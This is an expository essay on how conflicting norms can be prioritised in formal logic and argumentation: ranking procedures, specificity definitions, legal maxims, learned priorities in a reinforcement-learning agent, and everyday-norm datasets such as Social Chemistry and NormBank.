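| Procedure | Heating | Window | Order that gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Shut | Colonel's (3) |
| Reduction | On | Open | Major's (2) |
| Optimization | No duty | Shut | Captain's (1) |

So with one complete ranking, each of the three officers loses under one procedure.

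Alchourrón and Makinson's method gives a fourth answer if the orders are treated as ordinary "if … then" statements. In winter, any two of the orders are consistent, but all three together are not. The method keeps the colonel's and the major's, since the captain's is the most exposed. In ordinary logic, "if the heating is on, the window is open" and "the window is shut" imply that the heating is off. The corporal would therefore have a duty to leave the heating off, although no officer has ordered this.

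Liao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could read the colonel's order this way, but they count only what the orders explicitly require. Hansen gives a good reason for caution. If "Show your licence if the police stop you" worked like an ordinary conditional, a driver without a licence would have a duty not to be stopped.

### The last link and the weakest link

The difference between Greedy and Reduction becomes clearer if one treats each line of reasoning as an argument, a chain of norms that starts from a fact. The corporal has three:

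- Winter, so heating on (rank 1).
- Winter, so heating on, so window open (ranks 1 and 3).
- Winter, so window shut (rank 2).

The second and third arguments attack each other because their conclusions are contradictory. Which one prevails depends on how the ranks of the norms determine the strengths of the arguments. Under the *last-link* principle, an argument is as strong as its final norm, so the second argument has strength 3 and defeats the third. Under the *weakest-link* principle, an argument is as strong as its lowest-ranked norm, so the second argument has strength 1 and loses.

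Liao and colleagues prove that if the arguments are evaluated by stable semantics and the ranking is complete and without ties, Greedy gives the same conclusions as the weakest link, and Reduction the same as the last link. Optimization corresponds to the weakest link with some extra defeats. When the argument for a shut window defeats the argument for an open one, it also defeats the part of the open-window argument that ends with its weakest norm. Here that part is the argument for turning on the heating, so under Optimization the corporal has no duty to turn it on.

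Defeasible deontic logic gives the same answer as the last-link principle here, because its proof condition compares only rules with opposite conclusions. This assumes that whoever encodes the orders lets a duty to turn on the heating satisfy the condition of the colonel's order.

Greedy and the weakest link can give different results when norms tie. Suppose a guest has two norms of rank 1, "Bring wine" and "Bring flowers", and two stronger norms of rank 2, "If you bring wine, don't bring flowers" and "If you bring flowers, don't bring wine." Greedy gives two possible results, wine without flowers and flowers without wine. The weakest-link arguments also allow the guest to bring both, which breaks both rank 2 norms.

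Even "weakest link" has more than one meaning. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines both principles with two ways of comparing sets of rules. The *elitist* comparison makes one argument weaker than another if it contains a rule that ranks below every rule in the other. The *democratic* comparison makes it weaker if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other. The choice between them reverses the result for the corporal. The chain for opening the window has rules of rank 1 and 3, and the argument for shutting it has a rule of rank 2. The chain is weaker on the elitist comparison because 1 is below 2, but the argument for shutting the window is weaker on the democratic comparison because 2 is below 3.

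A long chain might also be weaker than any of its links. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) proposes that an argument should be *no stronger* than its weakest premise or rule, which allows it to be weaker. One method multiplies the weights of the steps, so two steps of weight 0.9 give an argument of strength 0.81, whereas the weakest-link method gives 0.9. But multiplication only makes sense if the numbers measure how much each step weighs, and a ranking gives only their order. The colonel's rank of 3 doesn't mean that the colonel's orders matter three times as much as the captain's.

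The principle can also affect how well a language model does the reasoning. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of defeasible reasoning, has tasks that use each principle. With its reasoning mode on, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B completed 37% of the last-link tasks but 17% of the weakest-link ones. This may be because a weakest-link comparison requires the model to track the whole chain.

### Which norm should give way?

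Greedy is quick to compute, and with a complete ranking it always gives exactly one result. It also goes back to the top of the ranking after each step, which avoids an obvious mistake. In an example of Hansen's, a doctor says "Wear a scarf if you go out", your job requires you to go out, and your friends don't want you to wear a scarf. The doctor ranks highest and your friends lowest. A procedure that went through the list only once would skip the doctor's order, because nothing had yet required you to go out, and you would end up going out without a scarf. Greedy returns to the doctor's order as soon as your job requires you to go out, so you wear the scarf. Cassano, Areces and Castro (2018), in *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules*, likewise choose the highest-ranked default available at each step, and show that their logic always gives at least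 one result.

But suppose your job doesn't require you to go out, and only your sister, who ranks below your friends, wants you to. Greedy follows your friends first, then your sister, so you go out without a scarf, which satisfies the two lower norms but breaks the highest one. Greedy breaks the colonel's order in the same way. Its answer also changes once the corporal starts to follow it. Before the corporal turns on the heating, Greedy requires the window to stay shut. Once the heating is on, the colonel's order applies from the start, and all three procedures require an open window.

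Reduction avoids this reversal because it includes the consequences of the captain's order from the start. Brewka and Thomas Eiter, who devised the approach for logic programs, reasoned that anyone who accepts a conclusion should use it everywhere when deciding which other rules apply. In the scarf case, the result under Reduction is that you go out with a scarf, as the doctor ordered.

Hansen objects that this gives too much influence to the lowest norm. If your sister had said nothing, you would have no duty to go out, the doctor's order would not apply, and you would have to respect your friends' wish. Her request cancels your duty to respect their wish, although she ranks below them. In the same way, the captain's order leads the corporal to disobey the major.

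Reduction may also give no result. Suppose the doctor's order to wear a scarf if you go out ranks first, your friends now ask you to go out and not wear a scarf, and your aunt, who ranks last, wants a letter. If you guess that you will do as your friends ask, the doctor's order applies and overrules them. If you guess that you won't, nothing requires you to go out, so the doctor's order doesn't apply and your friends' request stands. No guess matches the result it leads to, so reduction doesn't even give you a duty to write to your aunt. Hansen notes that Horty's logic has the same problem. Horty suggests that one could exclude such circular sets of rules, change the definition of a proper scenario or accept that some theories have no result.

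In other cases Reduction gives two results, even with a complete ranking. Liao and colleagues have an abstract example with the same structure as these rules for Christmas, again from lowest to highest:

- "At Christmas, invite your uncle."
- "At Christmas, don't invite your uncle."
- "If you invite your uncle, invite your aunt."
- "If you invite your aunt, invite your uncle."

If you guess that you will invite both, the fourth rule requires you to invite your uncle and outranks the ban, so the rules produce the result you guessed. If you guess that you won't invite your uncle, only the first two rules apply and the ban overrides the other, which also matches the guess. Horty's definitions seem to allow only the second result, because in the first the ban defeats the original reason for inviting your uncle, and the only reason left for each invitation is the other.

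When a theory has several results, Horty describes three ways to proceed. You can pick a result arbitrarily, treat whatever appears in any result as something you ought to do, or accept only what appears in all of them. In the Christmas case, the second option implies that you both ought and ought not to invite your uncle, and the third implies nothing about whether to invite him.

Hansen himself thinks lower norms should give way to higher ones, and the main example is a party. Your mother says that if you drink, you mustn't drive. Your best friend says that if you go to the party, you must drive. An acquaintance says that if you go, you must have a drink. Your mother ranks highest and the acquaintance lowest. These norms have exactly the same structure as the corporal's orders. Under Greedy, you must drink and drive. Under Reduction, you must drink and not drive. Under Optimization, you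 must drive and have no duty to drink, which is by far the most sensible answer. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2016), in *Prioritized Norms and Defaults in Formal Argumentation*, find Hansen's argument against a duty to drink convincing.

Optimization can also give odd results. Suppose the lowest norm is "Visit your aunt on Sunday", the next is "If you visit your aunt, take your shoes off", and the highest is "If you visit your aunt, keep your shoes on." Optimization keeps both rules about shoes, because they conflict only if you visit. It then drops the visit, because adding it would create the conflict. Under Greedy and Reduction, you should visit your aunt and keep your shoes on. Liao and colleagues use norms with this structure to show that Optimization can leave a person with no duties. It seems wrong to cancel the visit over a conflict about shoes when no norm forbids visiting.

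In 2017 Liao and colleagues reported that researchers had not agreed on how to turn the priorities of norms into the strengths of arguments, and they do not claim that any of their own three procedures is the right one. They recommend choosing one to suit the application, including the computing time available, since Reduction and Optimization can take far longer than Greedy. Joyce likewise treats the last link and the weakest link as alternative policies.

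### Someone who supplies only a ranking

When no norm brings about the condition of another, a complete ranking without ties is enough for these three procedures to agree. Each lets the higher norm prevail wherever two applicable norms conflict. For example, the procedures agree on "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" and "You shouldn't criticise a gift" once the two are ranked, because both norms depend only on what has already happened.

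A small addition to the story of the jumper creates a chain. Suppose the jumper is too small and someone ranks these rules of thumb from lowest to highest:

- "Tell a friend if their present doesn't fit."
- "Keep a present that a friend chose for you."
- "If you've told a friend that their present doesn't fit, let them exchange it."

Greedy requires the recipient to mention the size and keep the jumper. Reduction requires them to mention the size and let the friend exchange it. Optimization requires only that they keep it. Reasonable people do each of these things, and the person who ranked the rules may never have considered which one the ranking should require.

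That person could choose a procedure as well as a ranking, but this may not be enough. Any procedure that uses only the structure and the ranks must resolve the corporal's case and the party guest's case the same way. But someone might think that the guest should ignore the acquaintance while the corporal should obey the captain, because a captain's order is binding, unlike an invitation to have a drink. To get both answers, they would have to specify more about the norms than their ranks, or decide separately for each chain which norm should give way.

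## Where does the ordering come from, and can specificity be computed?

The procedures described so far all need somebody to supply a ranking. To rank norms by authority or date, a program needs a record of who issued each norm and when, since the wording seldom shows either. Specificity is more promising because a program might be able to work it out from the norms themselves. For example, "You shouldn't criticise a gift" has one condition, that the thing is a gift. "It's fine to say a gift doesn't fit if the giver asks" has that condition and another, that the giver asks. A program can compare the two lists of conditions and find that the second norm is more specific.

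The comparison is harder when the conditions use different words, or when a conclusion depends on several rules in a row. Computer scientists have tried to define specificity for such cases since the 1980s.

### Poole's definition

Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, compares whole arguments rather than single rules. An argument is a conclusion g together with the set D of default rules that lead to it. Poole separates necessary facts, Fₙ, which hold in every case ("emus are birds"), from contingent facts, which happen to hold in the case at hand ("Edna is an emu").

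An argument (D₁, g₁) is *more general* than an argument (D₂, g₂) if there is a possible fact Fₚ that meets three conditions:

1. Fₚ, D₁ and Fₙ together entail g₁.
2. Fₚ, D₂ and Fₙ do not entail g₂.
3. Fₚ, D₂ and Fₙ do not entail g₁.

An argument is *strictly more specific* than its rival if the rival is more general than it is, and not the other way round.

Suppose that birds usually fly, emus usually don't, and Edna is an emu. The possible fact "Edna is a bird" makes only the argument that she flies apply. "Edna is an emu" makes both arguments apply, because emus are birds. The argument that Edna doesn't fly is therefore strictly more specific, and Poole's system prefers it.

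Without the third condition, one could choose "Edna doesn't fly" as the possible fact, which is already the emu argument's conclusion and doesn't depend on the rule about emus. The comparison leaves out the contingent facts because they make both arguments apply, so nothing could separate the two if they were included. The possible facts also have to be simple statements, or several joined by "and". Otherwise one could choose "Edna is an emu or doesn't fly", which would make only the emu argument apply, and the comparison would end in a tie.

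The definition also works for chains of rules. Students are usually adults, adults usually have jobs, and students usually don't. If Fred is a student, one argument concludes that he has a job because he is an adult, and another concludes directly that he doesn't. The direct argument is strictly more specific, since knowing only that Fred is an adult would make only the first argument apply.

Poole gives an abstract example in which the definition leads to an odd result. In everyday terms, Fred and Anna are a couple, and both are students. Each probably has no job, so one would expect "this couple has no wages" to prevail over "this couple has two wages". But the possible fact that Fred is a student and Anna has no job makes the argument for no wages apply without making the argument for two wages apply. The argument for no wages is therefore not strictly more specific, and neither argument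 prevails.

### Prakken's objections and repair

Prakken (1991), in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law*, applies Poole's idea to legal arguments and defends it in one disputed case. The landlord must deal with maintenance deficiencies, such as a wall with loose bricks, and the tenant must deal with dangerous situations, such as a wall with loose bricks near a road. When the wall is near a road, the argument that the tenant must act uses more of the facts, so it wins under a definition by the computer scientist Ronald Loui. Under Poole's definition, neither argument is more specific. Prakken sides with Poole because the tenant's duty covers dangers of every kind, so nobody can tell from the rules whether their author meant it as an exception to the landlord's duty.

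Prakken has two objections, however. One is that Poole's definition compares final conclusions and ignores conflicts along the way. Suppose a household has these rules:

- "Guests don't get breakfast."
- "Guests with a suitcase are staying the night."
- "Guests who are staying the night get breakfast."
- "Guests with a suitcase who are on their way to the airport aren't staying the night."

Suppose a guest arrives with a suitcase on the way to the airport. The argument "suitcase, so staying the night, so breakfast" is strictly more specific than "guest, so no breakfast", so it takes priority under Poole's definition. But the guest isn't staying the night, because a more specific rule about guests on their way to the airport defeats that step.

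The other objection is that Poole writes defaults as ordinary "if … then" statements, which can also be used backwards. In Prakken's example, Bob killed somebody while defending himself against an attack. The rules are that anyone who kills is guilty, that anyone who kills in self-defence is not guilty, and that defending oneself against an attack is self-defence. The first rule implies that Bob is guilty, and the second, used backwards, then implies that he did not act in self-defence. The program would therefore report a dispute about self-defence, although none of the rules gives a reason to doubt it.

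Prakken's repair replaces the "if … then" statements with Reiter's defaults, which lead only from condition to conclusion. It also applies the comparison step by step. A set of rules is *preferred* if:

1. every smaller argument inside it is also preferred, and
2. for each new conclusion it adds, it is strictly more specific than every argument for the opposite, apart from arguments that clash with another preferred argument.

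With this definition, the guest gets no breakfast and Bob is not guilty. It also gives a sensible answer when the wall case is extended with a rule that loose bricks near a *seldom used* road are not dangerous. The landlord must then act, because the tenant's argument now depends on a defeated step, even though the landlord's argument is still no more specific than the tenant's.

Some cases are still circular. Suppose Ana and Ben are both invited to a party. People usually come if invited, but Ben stays away if Ana comes, and Ana stays away if Ben comes. We can't tell whether the argument that Ana comes is preferred until we know whether the argument that Ben comes is defeated, and that depends on whether Ana comes. Prakken suggests restricting the rules so that such circles cannot arise.

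The answer can also depend on how the encoder divides a norm into rules. A sales contract obliges the seller to deliver and the buyer to pay, but the seller need not deliver to a buyer who refuses to pay. If one rule contains both duties, the exception defeats the whole rule, and the program can no longer derive the buyer's duty to pay. If each duty has its own rule, the buyer must still pay. Prakken thinks that the right answer depends on whether the two duties are connected, and that this is not a question of logic.

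### What a program has to know

Both definitions require a list of which conditions entail which others. If nobody has entered "emus are birds", then only the emu argument applies given "Edna is an emu", only the bird argument applies given "Edna is a bird", and neither is more specific. In one of Prakken's legal examples, a contract binds only the parties, but a rental contract for a house also binds anyone who later buys the house. A program can recognise the exception only if the list includes the fact that a rental contract is a contract. Poole and Prakken need the same list, although defaults work in both directions for Poole and in one direction for Prakken.

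The definitions rank only some of the rules about the ugly jumper. If a remark about fit counts as criticism, the permission to mention the size is strictly more specific than the ban on criticising gifts, so nobody has to rank them by hand. "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" is neither more nor less specific than the ban, because people ask for opinions about many things besides gifts. But an encoder thinking of the jumper might write the truth rule's conditions as "gift, asks, ugly". Adding "gift" makes the rule strictly more specific than the ban, so it would override the ban.

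Even with a complete list, Poole's relation cannot simply serve as a priority ordering, because it is not transitive. One argument can be at least as specific as a second, and the second as a third, without the first being at least as specific as the third. Users of the relation long overlooked this defect, which Wirth and Stolzenburg (2013) demonstrate in *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, contrary to an earlier claim. They propose a transitive replacement, but the known ways of computing it are only slightly better than those for Poole's version. Loui, Norman and colleagues, in *Computing Specificity*, also had to revise Poole's concept to write a reasonably efficient program.

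In full first-order logic, a program may never finish checking whether a set of defaults is consistent with the facts. Poole notes that the task is much easier if the entailments form a simple hierarchy, as they do with emus and birds, because the program can look them up. Most rules of thumb have only a few conditions, so the computation should be manageable, but somebody still has to supply the hierarchy.

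### "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables"

Olson and colleagues question whether a preference for the more specific norm is needed at all. They call it a red herring. Their Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus models a listener who hears one person state norms over time and works out what that person now believes. An act may be obligatory, impermissible or optional, where "optional" means neither of the other two. The main rules are these:

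- If the speaker said that an act is obligatory, every more general act is obligatory too. A later statement cancels this if it denies the obligation for the same act or a more general one.
- If the speaker said that an act is impermissible, every more specific act is impermissible too. A later statement can make an exception for the same act or a more specific one.
- If the speaker said that an act is optional, no more general act is impermissible and no more specific act is obligatory. Later statements can cancel these conclusions too.

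The rule for prohibitions follows from the one for obligations. Cooking peppers entails cooking vegetables, so not cooking vegetables entails not cooking peppers. A ban on cooking vegetables is an obligation not to cook them, and this obligation also applies to the more general act of not cooking peppers.

Suppose a sister says "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning." A lawyer might call the ban an exception that prevails because it is more specific. Under the calculus, the two statements don't conflict, whichever comes first. The obligation to cook extends to whatever cooking entails, but not to cooking vegetables, while the ban on cooking vegetables covers particular ones such as peppers and carrots. Both rules apply on Monday morning, and the listener can follow both by making an omelette.

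The same reasoning holds when "You must cook" is paired with "Helping to cook is optional", and when "Cooking is optional" is paired with "You cannot cook vegetables". Olson and colleagues prove that in each case the narrower norm applies where the two overlap, whichever came first. They prove a similar result for acts that overlap only partly. If cooking vegetables is forbidden and helping to cook is optional, then helping to cook vegetables is forbidden.

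These results avoid the mistake of the sensor program, which reported a conflict even when the agent could choose a position that respected both norms. The calculus requires only *some* way of carrying out the obligation, which is closer to what people usually mean. However, it can also miss a real conflict. If the kitchen contains only vegetables, the sister's two instructions conflict, but a program would detect this only if somebody added the fact that, on this occasion, cooking entails cooking vegetables.

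### When the general norm comes later

Some pairs do conflict under the calculus, and the later statement then overrides the earlier one. If the sister first bans cooking vegetables on Monday and later tells the listener to help with them that morning, helping becomes an exception to the ban, which still covers other ways of cooking vegetables. This result agrees with both *lex posterior* and *lex specialis* because the later norm is also more specific.

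In the reverse order, the sister first tells the listener to help cook vegetables on Monday and later forbids anyone to cook them that morning. By Theorem 10 of Olson and colleagues, the ban completely cancels the obligation for Monday morning. The listener is not permitted to help cook vegetables and no longer has even the more general duty to help cook.

Here the calculus contradicts the traditional legal formula that an earlier special law survives a later general one. Under that formula, the listener must still help with the vegetables. So the claim that *lex specialis* is a red herring is too strong. In many examples the preference for the specific norm makes no difference because the norms are compatible, but here they conflict, and the calculus gives priority to the later norm even though the earlier one is more specific.

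Olson and colleagues have a reason for this, since they model one person whose views change, whereas Horty, whose earlier work on deontic conflicts was closer to legal theory, treated norms as an unordered set. A sister who has just banned cooking vegetables may well have changed her mind. But neither the date nor the scope seems to settle such cases in general. Suppose parents tell a babysitter "Give Leo his medicine at eight" and add, as they leave, "Don't give the children anything after supper." Under the calculus Leo goes without his medicine, which is surely not what the parents want. If the first instruction was "Give Leo a biscuit at eight", most babysitters would take the second to cancel it. The calculus gives this result, and the legal formula would give the wrong one. The dates and scopes are the same in both cases, but Leo needs the medicine more than the biscuit.

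Because later statements take priority, the order of the gift rules also matters. If somebody says "You shouldn't criticise a gift" and then "It's fine to say a gift doesn't fit if the giver asks", the permission is an exception to the ban. In the opposite order, the ban cancels the permission. Few people who heard both sentences together would think the order made such a difference. This is a practical problem because a dialogue system from 2026 follows this calculus.

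### Arguing about which rule prevails

When date and authority favor different laws, people usually argue about which criterion should count. Brewka's *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* shows how to express such arguments in a logic program. Each rule has a name, so other rules can refer to it and draw conclusions about its rank. *Lex posterior* then becomes an ordinary default rule that a more recent law prevails over an older one.

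Brewka's main example, from Thomas Gordon, concerns a woman who has a security interest in a ship, meaning a claim on it as security for a debt. She wants to know whether the claim is "perfected", which roughly means enforceable against other creditors. She possesses the ship but has not filed a financing statement. Possession is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires filing for a claim on a ship. The Code is more recent, but it is state law and the Act is federal law.

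The program reasons as follows:

1. Both laws apply and they lead to opposite conclusions, so it looks for a ranking.
2. *Lex posterior* ranks the Code above the Act, and *lex superior* ranks the Act above the Code. Nothing ranks the two maxims, so they block each other and the question remains open.
3. Somebody adds a further rule, that *lex superior* prevails over *lex posterior* for these two laws.
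4. The program derives that the Act prevails over the Code, and then that the claim is not perfected.

The computation takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of rules, although the extra rules that make rankings transitive can greatly enlarge a program. Brewka keeps it fast by examining one rule at a time, so the program may miss a conclusion that depends on two preferred rules jointly defeating two others. If two rules each imply that the other should prevail, the program accepts neither. In an earlier system of Brewka's, such a pair left the program with no result.

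Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor developed a method that Brewka describes as very close to his own and partly based on a preliminary version of his work. They treat reasoning as a contest between arguments, so the claim that the Act prevails because it is federal law is itself an argument, which an opponent can attack like any other.

In the variable-priority version of Horty's default logic, some defaults have conclusions about which default ranks higher. A set of defaults is acceptable only if it passes the usual tests under the ranking that its own conclusions support. In the ship case, someone who relies on *lex superior* must judge the two laws with the Act ranked first, and cannot also use *lex posterior* to defend the Code.

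These systems still need a source for each priority, but they make that source visible, so people can dispute it. In Brewka's example, somebody simply asserts the rule that ranks the maxims. If somebody else asserts the opposite, the program needs a rule about those two rules. The argument ends when the participants reach a priority they all accept, and the logic cannot guarantee that one exists.

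### Reasons to ignore a reason

Horty also covers *exclusionary* reasons, a kind of priority that a ranking cannot express. The term comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz and means a reason for disregarding another reason. In Horty's logic, the conclusion of one default can be that another default is "out". The excluded default then no longer counts as triggered, even if its condition holds, so it can't support a conclusion or defeat another default.

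Suppose the friend who gave the jumper says "Tell me honestly, and don't worry about my feelings." An encoder could either rank candour above tact or treat the remark as excluding the ban on criticising gifts. With only the ranking, the ban still defeats any rule below it, such as "Join in when your friends are joking", so if everyone at the table started making fun of the jumper, the recipient would have to stay out of it. Nothing would prevent the recipient from joining in if the ban were excluded. Before choosing between the two, the encoder has to decide, as a matter of interpretation, whether the friend meant to allow that.

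### Choosing the ranking to get the result

Lawyers in court usually can't change the facts or the law, but they can argue that one rule should prevail over another. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, study what one can achieve by changing only the superiority relation of a defeasible theory. In one example, Charlie, an immigrant and the son of an Italian, applies to join the Italian army under a law of 1992. The army rejects him under an article of the constitution, citing *lex superior*. His lawyer accepts the facts and the rules but argues that the law of 1992 prevails under *lex specialis* because it deals explicitly with cases like his.

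In another example, based on a legal dispute, a couple who both have cystic fibrosis want medically assisted reproduction so that their child will be healthy. Italian law allowed it only for sterile couples, and they were not sterile. Standard medical practice in fifteen European countries allowed it for non-sterile couples with a genetic disorder. The Italian judge ranks the statute first because medical practice is not a proper legal rule. The European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking, and that change alone makes the couple candidates for treatment.

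A ranking cannot establish a conclusion that no chain of rules supports, or one that depends on both a statement and its negation. It also cannot remove a conclusion if no rule opposes that conclusion or any step leading to it.

Between these extremes, finding a suitable ranking can be hard. Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A program can quickly compute what follows from a given ranking, but no known method quickly finds the right ranking in every case. With twenty pairs of conflicting rules, each ranked one way, ranked the other way or left unranked, there are up to 3²⁰ possibilities, almost 3.5 billion. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, making a formula true, into a set of defeasible rules. Each atom in the formula has a rule for it and a rule against it, and ranking one above the other sets the atom to true or false. A method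 that always found the right ranking quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

There may also be several rankings that give the wanted result. In the earlier party example, the last train outranked the cake and the babysitter outranked the washing-up, so the guest had to leave. Somebody who wants the guest to stay could either rank the washing-up above both reasons to leave, or reverse the two original rankings so that the cake outranks the train and the washing-up outranks the babysitter. If another guest does the washing-up, the first solution no longer works, and they would have to rank the cake above both the train and the babysitter. The second solution would need only one more ranking, the cake above the babysitter.

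Governatori and colleagues suggest that lawyers first find out whether a change of ranking would help, and then look for an argument for the change. This is reasonable for an advocate, whose opponent will do the same. It doesn't work for someone who wants to use a ranking to decide what to do. If they choose the ranking because it leads to a conclusion they already favour, it gives them no further reason to accept that conclusion.

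### An agent that learns its priorities

One can also build the ranking from judgements about particular cases. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The proposal adds a module based on Horty's logic with fixed priorities, which limits the program to actions that fit its duties. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a first implementation.

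The agent lives in a simulated world of square tiles and has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water. If the agent collides with somebody on the bridge, it may push them in. It should learn two rules:

- If somebody is on the bridge, don't push them off.
- If somebody is in the water, rescue them.

The rules conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water. The agent starts with no rules and no ranking. Once it has both rules but still no ranking, it picks one at random whenever they conflict.

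A "moral judge" intervenes when the agent does something wrong. The judge names the duty the agent should have followed and the fact that gave rise to it, for example "rescue" and "somebody is in the water". The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't have it yet, and ranks that rule above every rule it relied on in that case. After one correction of this kind, the agent always puts rescue before not pushing.

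In Dargasz's experiments the judge is a program with both rules and their ranking written into it. The agent's priorities therefore come from the programmer, and the agent receives them one case at a time. People could act as the judge instead, and Dargasz points out that they already correct each other by giving reasons. Asking people to judge cases has an advantage over asking them to rank all their norms in advance, since many people find it easier to judge a case than to compare two principles.

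But a judgement about one case then becomes a ranking for every case with the same two reasons. A judge who approves of pushing one adult into shallow water to save a drowning child has not thereby approved of pushing three children into a torrent, yet the agent would treat both cases alike unless somebody gave it different facts. Dargasz discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

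Judges who disagree would cause a different problem, because Dargasz's learning procedure adds rankings but never withdraws them. Suppose one judge ranks rescue above not pushing, and a second judge later corrects the agent in the opposite direction. Each rule now outranks the other, so under Horty's definitions each defeats the other whenever they conflict. The agent would then recognise neither duty and carry on delivering its package. Further corrections wouldn't help, because the procedure ranks the right rule above only the rules the agent relied on, and here it relied on none.

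## Do rules of thumb contain what these devices need?

To rank two norms, a program needs to know who issued them, when, which cases they cover, or how someone has already ranked them. Researchers have collected several hundred thousand everyday norms since 2020, so one can check how much of this information they include.

### What the collections record

Most of this work goes back to Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020. Its 292,000 rules of thumb come from US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers read short descriptions of situations and wrote down everyday norms relevant to them. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources for the situations: a Reddit forum for confessions, another where people ask whether they behaved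 badly, a set of very short stories about daily life, and the advice column Dear Abby. For the situation "Asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex", one rule is "It's okay to ask your significant other to stop doing something you're uncomfortable with."

Each rule consists of a judgment ("It's okay") and an action (the rest). Workers labeled each rule on twelve dimensions, including whether the judgment is good or bad, which moral concern lies behind it, how much cultural pressure people feel about the action, and whether the action is legal. They also estimated how many people would agree with the rule. No label records who made the rule, when it arose, when it doesn't apply or which other rules it outranks.

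The collection also contains fewer ready-made conflicts than one would expect from its size. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) draws on the situations from the forum about bad behaviour. Many of these had only a few rules, usually all on the same side. To get rules on both sides, the researchers replaced the judgments with their opposites, which turns "It's okay to…" into something like "It's not okay to…". None of the legal maxims can settle the resulting total-total conflict, because both rules cover exactly the same cases and neither has an issuer or a date.

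Later collections include more context. NormAd-ETI has 2,600 stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each with a country and a rule of thumb. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, asked seven small language models whether the characters had behaved acceptably. The models were right in 43% to 51% of cases when they didn't see the rule, and in 64% to 71% when they did. A program that ranks norms can use the country as a condition. "Take your shoes off indoors" and "Keep your shoes on indoors" don't conflict if one is for Japan and the other for Italy.

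*NormGenesis* (2025) describes 360 norms from English, Korean and Chinese culture and illustrates them with dialogues. In some, a speaker breaks a norm and then repairs the damage, for instance by apologising. An encoder could use these to work out which duties follow a violation, but not which of two conflicting norms should prevail.

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) went furthest in recording conditions. For *NormBank*, they gave workers a setting and a behaviour and asked when people would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. The workers answered by choosing conditions from menus, such as roles, ages, times of day and countries, which they could join with "and" or "or". For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is just checking in. NormBank contains 155,000 norms with an average of 2.63 conditions each. *NormAct*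 (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated surroundings, uses NormBank entries as hints about unspoken norms.

Defeasible logic can make good use of such conditions. Ziems and colleagues point out that people may usually drink soda while they work, and that waiters may usually drink soda, but that a waiter may not drink soda while working. The last norm combines the conditions of the other two, so a program can identify it as more specific than either and give it priority.

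NormBank's labels are harder to use because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do. Customers in a café are expected to drink coffee, for example, but they have no duty to. Ziems and colleagues chose these labels to describe behaviour rather than judge it. Anyone who translates NormBank into obligations and permissions therefore has to decide, norm by norm, which sense the worker meant.

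### Can agreement replace authority?

Most rules of thumb have no issuing body. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that a norm among strangers exists when people conventionally approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. Nobody enacts such a norm or can change it alone. A worker who types "You shouldn't criticise a gift" reports a norm but doesn't issue one, so ranking rules by who typed them would make no sense. Some everyday norms do have an issuer, such as a parent or a host, and *lex superior* can work inside a household. But most norms in the collections belong to everybody.

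The nearest substitute is probably the workers' estimate of how many people agree with a rule, chosen from under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90% and over 90%. A program could let the rule with more support win, on the theory that a norm almost everyone accepts has something like the authority of the whole community.

This would work only if the estimates reliably distinguished one rule from another. Galarnyk and colleagues looked at the only 400 rules in Social Chemistry with estimates from 50 people each. The estimates had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

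People may still have accepted most of the rules. If nearly everybody picks one of the top two answers for nearly every rule, alpha can be close to zero even though there is little real dissent. But then the answers don't show which of two rules has more support, which a ranking requires. Averaging doesn't help much if the differences are only noise. Most of the other rules have only one worker's label, so there is nothing to average. That worker was guessing what others think, and people tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions.

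Language models are somewhat more consistent with one another. Galarnyk and colleagues put the same question to eleven models from 2023 and 2024, and alpha was between 0.109 and 0.155, depending on the prompt. They also measured how far each model's answer was from the most common human answer, on a scale where 0 means the same option and 4 means the opposite end of the list. For the rules from Dear Abby, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.92 steps away on average with a plain prompt, but 0.69 when the prompt described the options in a table. The same change moved Llama 3.1 8B further from the human answers, from 0.84 to 1.45. A ranking built from these answers would depend partly on the layout of the question.

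It would also favour some people's views. All eleven models came closest to the answers of people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards richer people too, but that is less clear. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to those earning under $30,000.

Opinions about particular acts are easier to measure. In the survey behind *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), 555 Americans rated how appropriate it is to do things like belch, dance or work on a laptop in various situations. Each combination of the 37 behaviours and 15 situations received about 40 ratings, enough for fairly stable averages. Language models predicted these averages better than individual people did. So a model could probably estimate what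 Americans think of telling a friend that their present is ugly. But that estimate is already a verdict on the case, so somebody who has it no longer needs to rank candour against tact.

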